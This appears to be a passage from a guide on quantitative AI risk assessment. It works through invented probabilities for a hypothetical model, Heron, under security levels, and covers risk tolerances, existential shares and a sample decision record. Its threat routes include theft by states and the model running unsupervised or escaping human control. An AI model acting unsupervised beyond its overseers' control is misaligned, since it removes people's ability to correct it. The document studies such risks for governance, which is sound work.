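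Suppose each of the nine probabilities for Heron at SL4 is as likely to be too low as too high, with a 90% chance that the true value is between a third of the guess and three times the guess. If the errors are independent and their logarithms follow a bell curve, the average total is about 0.00019, twice the figure in the table. The average is higher because correcting a guess that is three times too low raises the total by more than correcting one that is three times too high lowers it. Heron passed on the original guesses but fails on the average, which is the better guide when a mistake could kill many people.

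The routes also share causes. A single flaw in the security software could let in criminals and a state and blind the staff who watch the model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the SL4 measures have such a flaw and really protect no better than SL3. The expected total is then:

0.9 × 0.000095 + 0.1 × 0.00045 ≈ 0.00013

This fails too. To keep the total within the tolerance, the assessor would have to be at least 98.6% sure that SL4 works as intended. Most developers would do better to test that assumption than to argue over whether criminals have a 0.2% or a 0.3% chance of stealing the model.

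The three rows can also leave out combinations. For example, a state might steal Heron, set it to work on research and lose control of it. The table omits this case unless the assessor includes it in the state's chance of disaster.

### Where the tolerance comes from

Heron's board has set its limit for an event that could kill thousands at one in 10,000 a year, a number that safety engineering usually applies to a single person's chance of dying. Risktec gives it as the most risk that hazardous industries may generally impose on any one member of the public. The same table puts "broadly acceptable" risk at one in a million.

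Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous flying. The limit for losing one aircraft is therefore about 11 times stricter than the board's limit for a catastrophe.

The board must also say whether the tolerance covers Heron alone or the whole industry. If five developers each ran a similar model at SL4, the combined risk would be about 0.00048 a year. Anthropic made this distinction in its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview. It judged the risk "very low" both as an addition to the risk other developers' models already posed and as the industry's total if every developer had similar models and practices.

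No calculation can settle how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that answering "How safe is safe enough?" requires a risk tolerance that society has accepted, and that AI governance has mostly skipped that discussion. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set this tolerance. Companies have been slow to state their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 0% for stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers. That framework has High and Critical thresholds, the terms OpenAI uses.

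### The existential part of the total

Heron's total already includes existential catastrophes, so the assessor estimates their share and doesn't add them again. Suppose that 1% of the catastrophes caused by criminals would be existential, and 10% of the catastrophes on the other two routes, where Heron might help build systems that nobody can control.

| Route at SL4 | All catastrophes | Existential share | Existential part |
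| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal group | 0.00002 | 1% | 0.0000002 |
| State | 0.00005 | 10% | 0.000005 |
| Unsupervised | 0.000025 | 10% | 0.0000025 |
| Total | 0.000095 | | 0.0000077 |

The existential part is only 8% of the total, or about 1 in 130,000 a year. But if it meant extinction, it would account for nearly all the expected deaths, about 62,000 a year compared with about nine from the other catastrophes if those killed 100,000 people each.

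Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, applied this kind of reasoning to a new particle collider in New York State, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists put the chance below 1 in 50 million over ten years and called this safe. Kent multiplied that limit by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so the limit alone was not reassuring enough.

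| Chance of global catastrophe | Source of the figure |
| --- | --- |
| 7.7 in a million a year | Heron at SL4 (invented) |
| 3 in a million | The most that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly would have accepted for the first atomic bomb tests |
| 1 in 100 million a year | Estimated chance that a 10-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth |
| Far below 1 in 10^15 a year | Kent's limit, scaled from British rules on radioactive waste |
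| Far below 1 in 10^22 a year | The same limit if future generations count equally |

Unlike other disasters, extinction also leaves nobody to learn from the mistake and prevents all future generations from existing. These are the usual reasons for tolerating much less risk of it.

Kent's limits are probably too strict to use for AI. A developer can't show that a risk is below 1 in 10^15 by multiplying guesses, because the chance of an error in the reasoning is far greater than that. The developer would need a solid argument that the route is impossible. Kent also accepts that benefits can justify a risk that isn't negligible, and AI might save many more lives than a collider. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats the tolerance as this kind of trade-off and examines how much extra extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster economic growth.

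Another objection is that Heron would add little to the danger people already face. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Spread evenly, AI's share is about 0.04% a year, some 50 times the existential part of Heron's risk. But AI's share is largely the sum of what models like Heron might do, so if every developer used it to excuse its own model, nobody would reduce it.

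Suppose the board sets a separate existential tolerance of one in a million a year, far looser than Kent's. Heron's existential risk at SL4 is almost eight times that, even though it passes the catastrophic test. Keeping the model in one data centre would reduce the risk to about 3.5 in a million. Most of what remains would come from the model running unsupervised, which better protection against theft barely affects.

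### The same decision without probabilities

A threshold rule could require SL4 before anyone runs a model that, with its refusals removed, can break into well-defended networks without guidance. Heron meets that description, so the developer can't run it at SL3. The rule leads to the same decision as the calculation but doesn't require any invented numbers.

It can also be easier to apply consistently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says thresholds should be specific enough that evaluators with the same resources reach the same finding. Two teams could agree on whether Heron broke into a test network, yet their estimates of the probability that a state would misuse Heron could still differ tenfold.

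Once SL4 is ready, though, the two methods differ. The rule lets Heron run whether the state's chance of disaster is 2% or 10%, because it depends only on what the model can do. Murray and colleagues object that such rules leave out how attackers behave, which targets are chosen and how ability leads to harm. They also say a skill that looks tolerable alone may be dangerous when combined with another. But if the 10% was only a nervous guess, ignoring it was right.

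Koessler and colleagues would use the calculation to set a rule, then mostly follow it. They want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable. For Heron, SL4 stops being enough when the state's chance of disaster passes about 2%, so the developer asks which ability would push it that high. If that ability is doing most of the work of AI research, it becomes the threshold for SL5, and testers can look for it directly.

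Verbal ratings are a third possibility, but they combine the weaknesses of both. Anthropic (2025) went through nine pathways to catastrophe for Claude Opus 4 and called the risk "very low but not negligible". It gave no probability because it thought the pathways were too poorly understood for its staff to agree on one. That is honest, but one reader may take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the first would stop Heron and the second would run it.

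### The decision record

A reviewer who took no part in the decision should be able to repeat it from the written record. Anthropic's policy once required a similar record. According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum post on the 2024 version, staff had to write a report making an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below the threshold, and send it to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The company's February 2026 Risk Report has headings for how each kind of harm could happen, what the models can do, the protections, changes since the last report, and the overall assessment.

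The record should include any dissent in the dissenter's own words, with the number they would change. METR set a useful precedent when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion, and criticised the rigour of the argument. Readers can compare the report with the review and decide for themselves.

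Each record also needs an expiry date. Anthropic noted in its report on Mythos Preview that small details of further training can change how a model behaves, so the report's findings might not apply even to a similar successor. Retraining Heron should therefore trigger a review at once.

| Entry | Heron's record |
| --- | --- |
| Decision, 7 January 2027 | Do not run Heron. Keep one encrypted copy offline and destroy the others. |
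| Reason | The risk at SL3 is 4.5 times the tolerance, and SL4 is not ready. |
| Assumptions | All nine probabilities with their ranges, the evidence for each, and the name of the person who estimated it. The existential shares are guesses with no data behind them. |
| Tolerances | 1 in 10,000 a year for catastrophe and one in a million for its existential part, both for Heron alone. The board chose them without public consultation. |
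| Most sensitive figure | The state's chance of disaster. Above 2.2%, SL4 is not enough. |
| Dissent | One reviewer puts that figure at 10%. Another thinks the existential tolerance is too strict and would let safety researchers use Heron on an isolated machine. |
| Next review | 7 April 2027, or immediately after retraining, a security breach or a new dangerous test result. |
| What would reverse the decision | Outside testers confirm SL4 at one site, and new evidence brings both totals within tolerance with the reviewer's 10% included. |
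| What would lead to deletion | Someone gets near the offline copy, or the developer finds a copy it had not recorded. |
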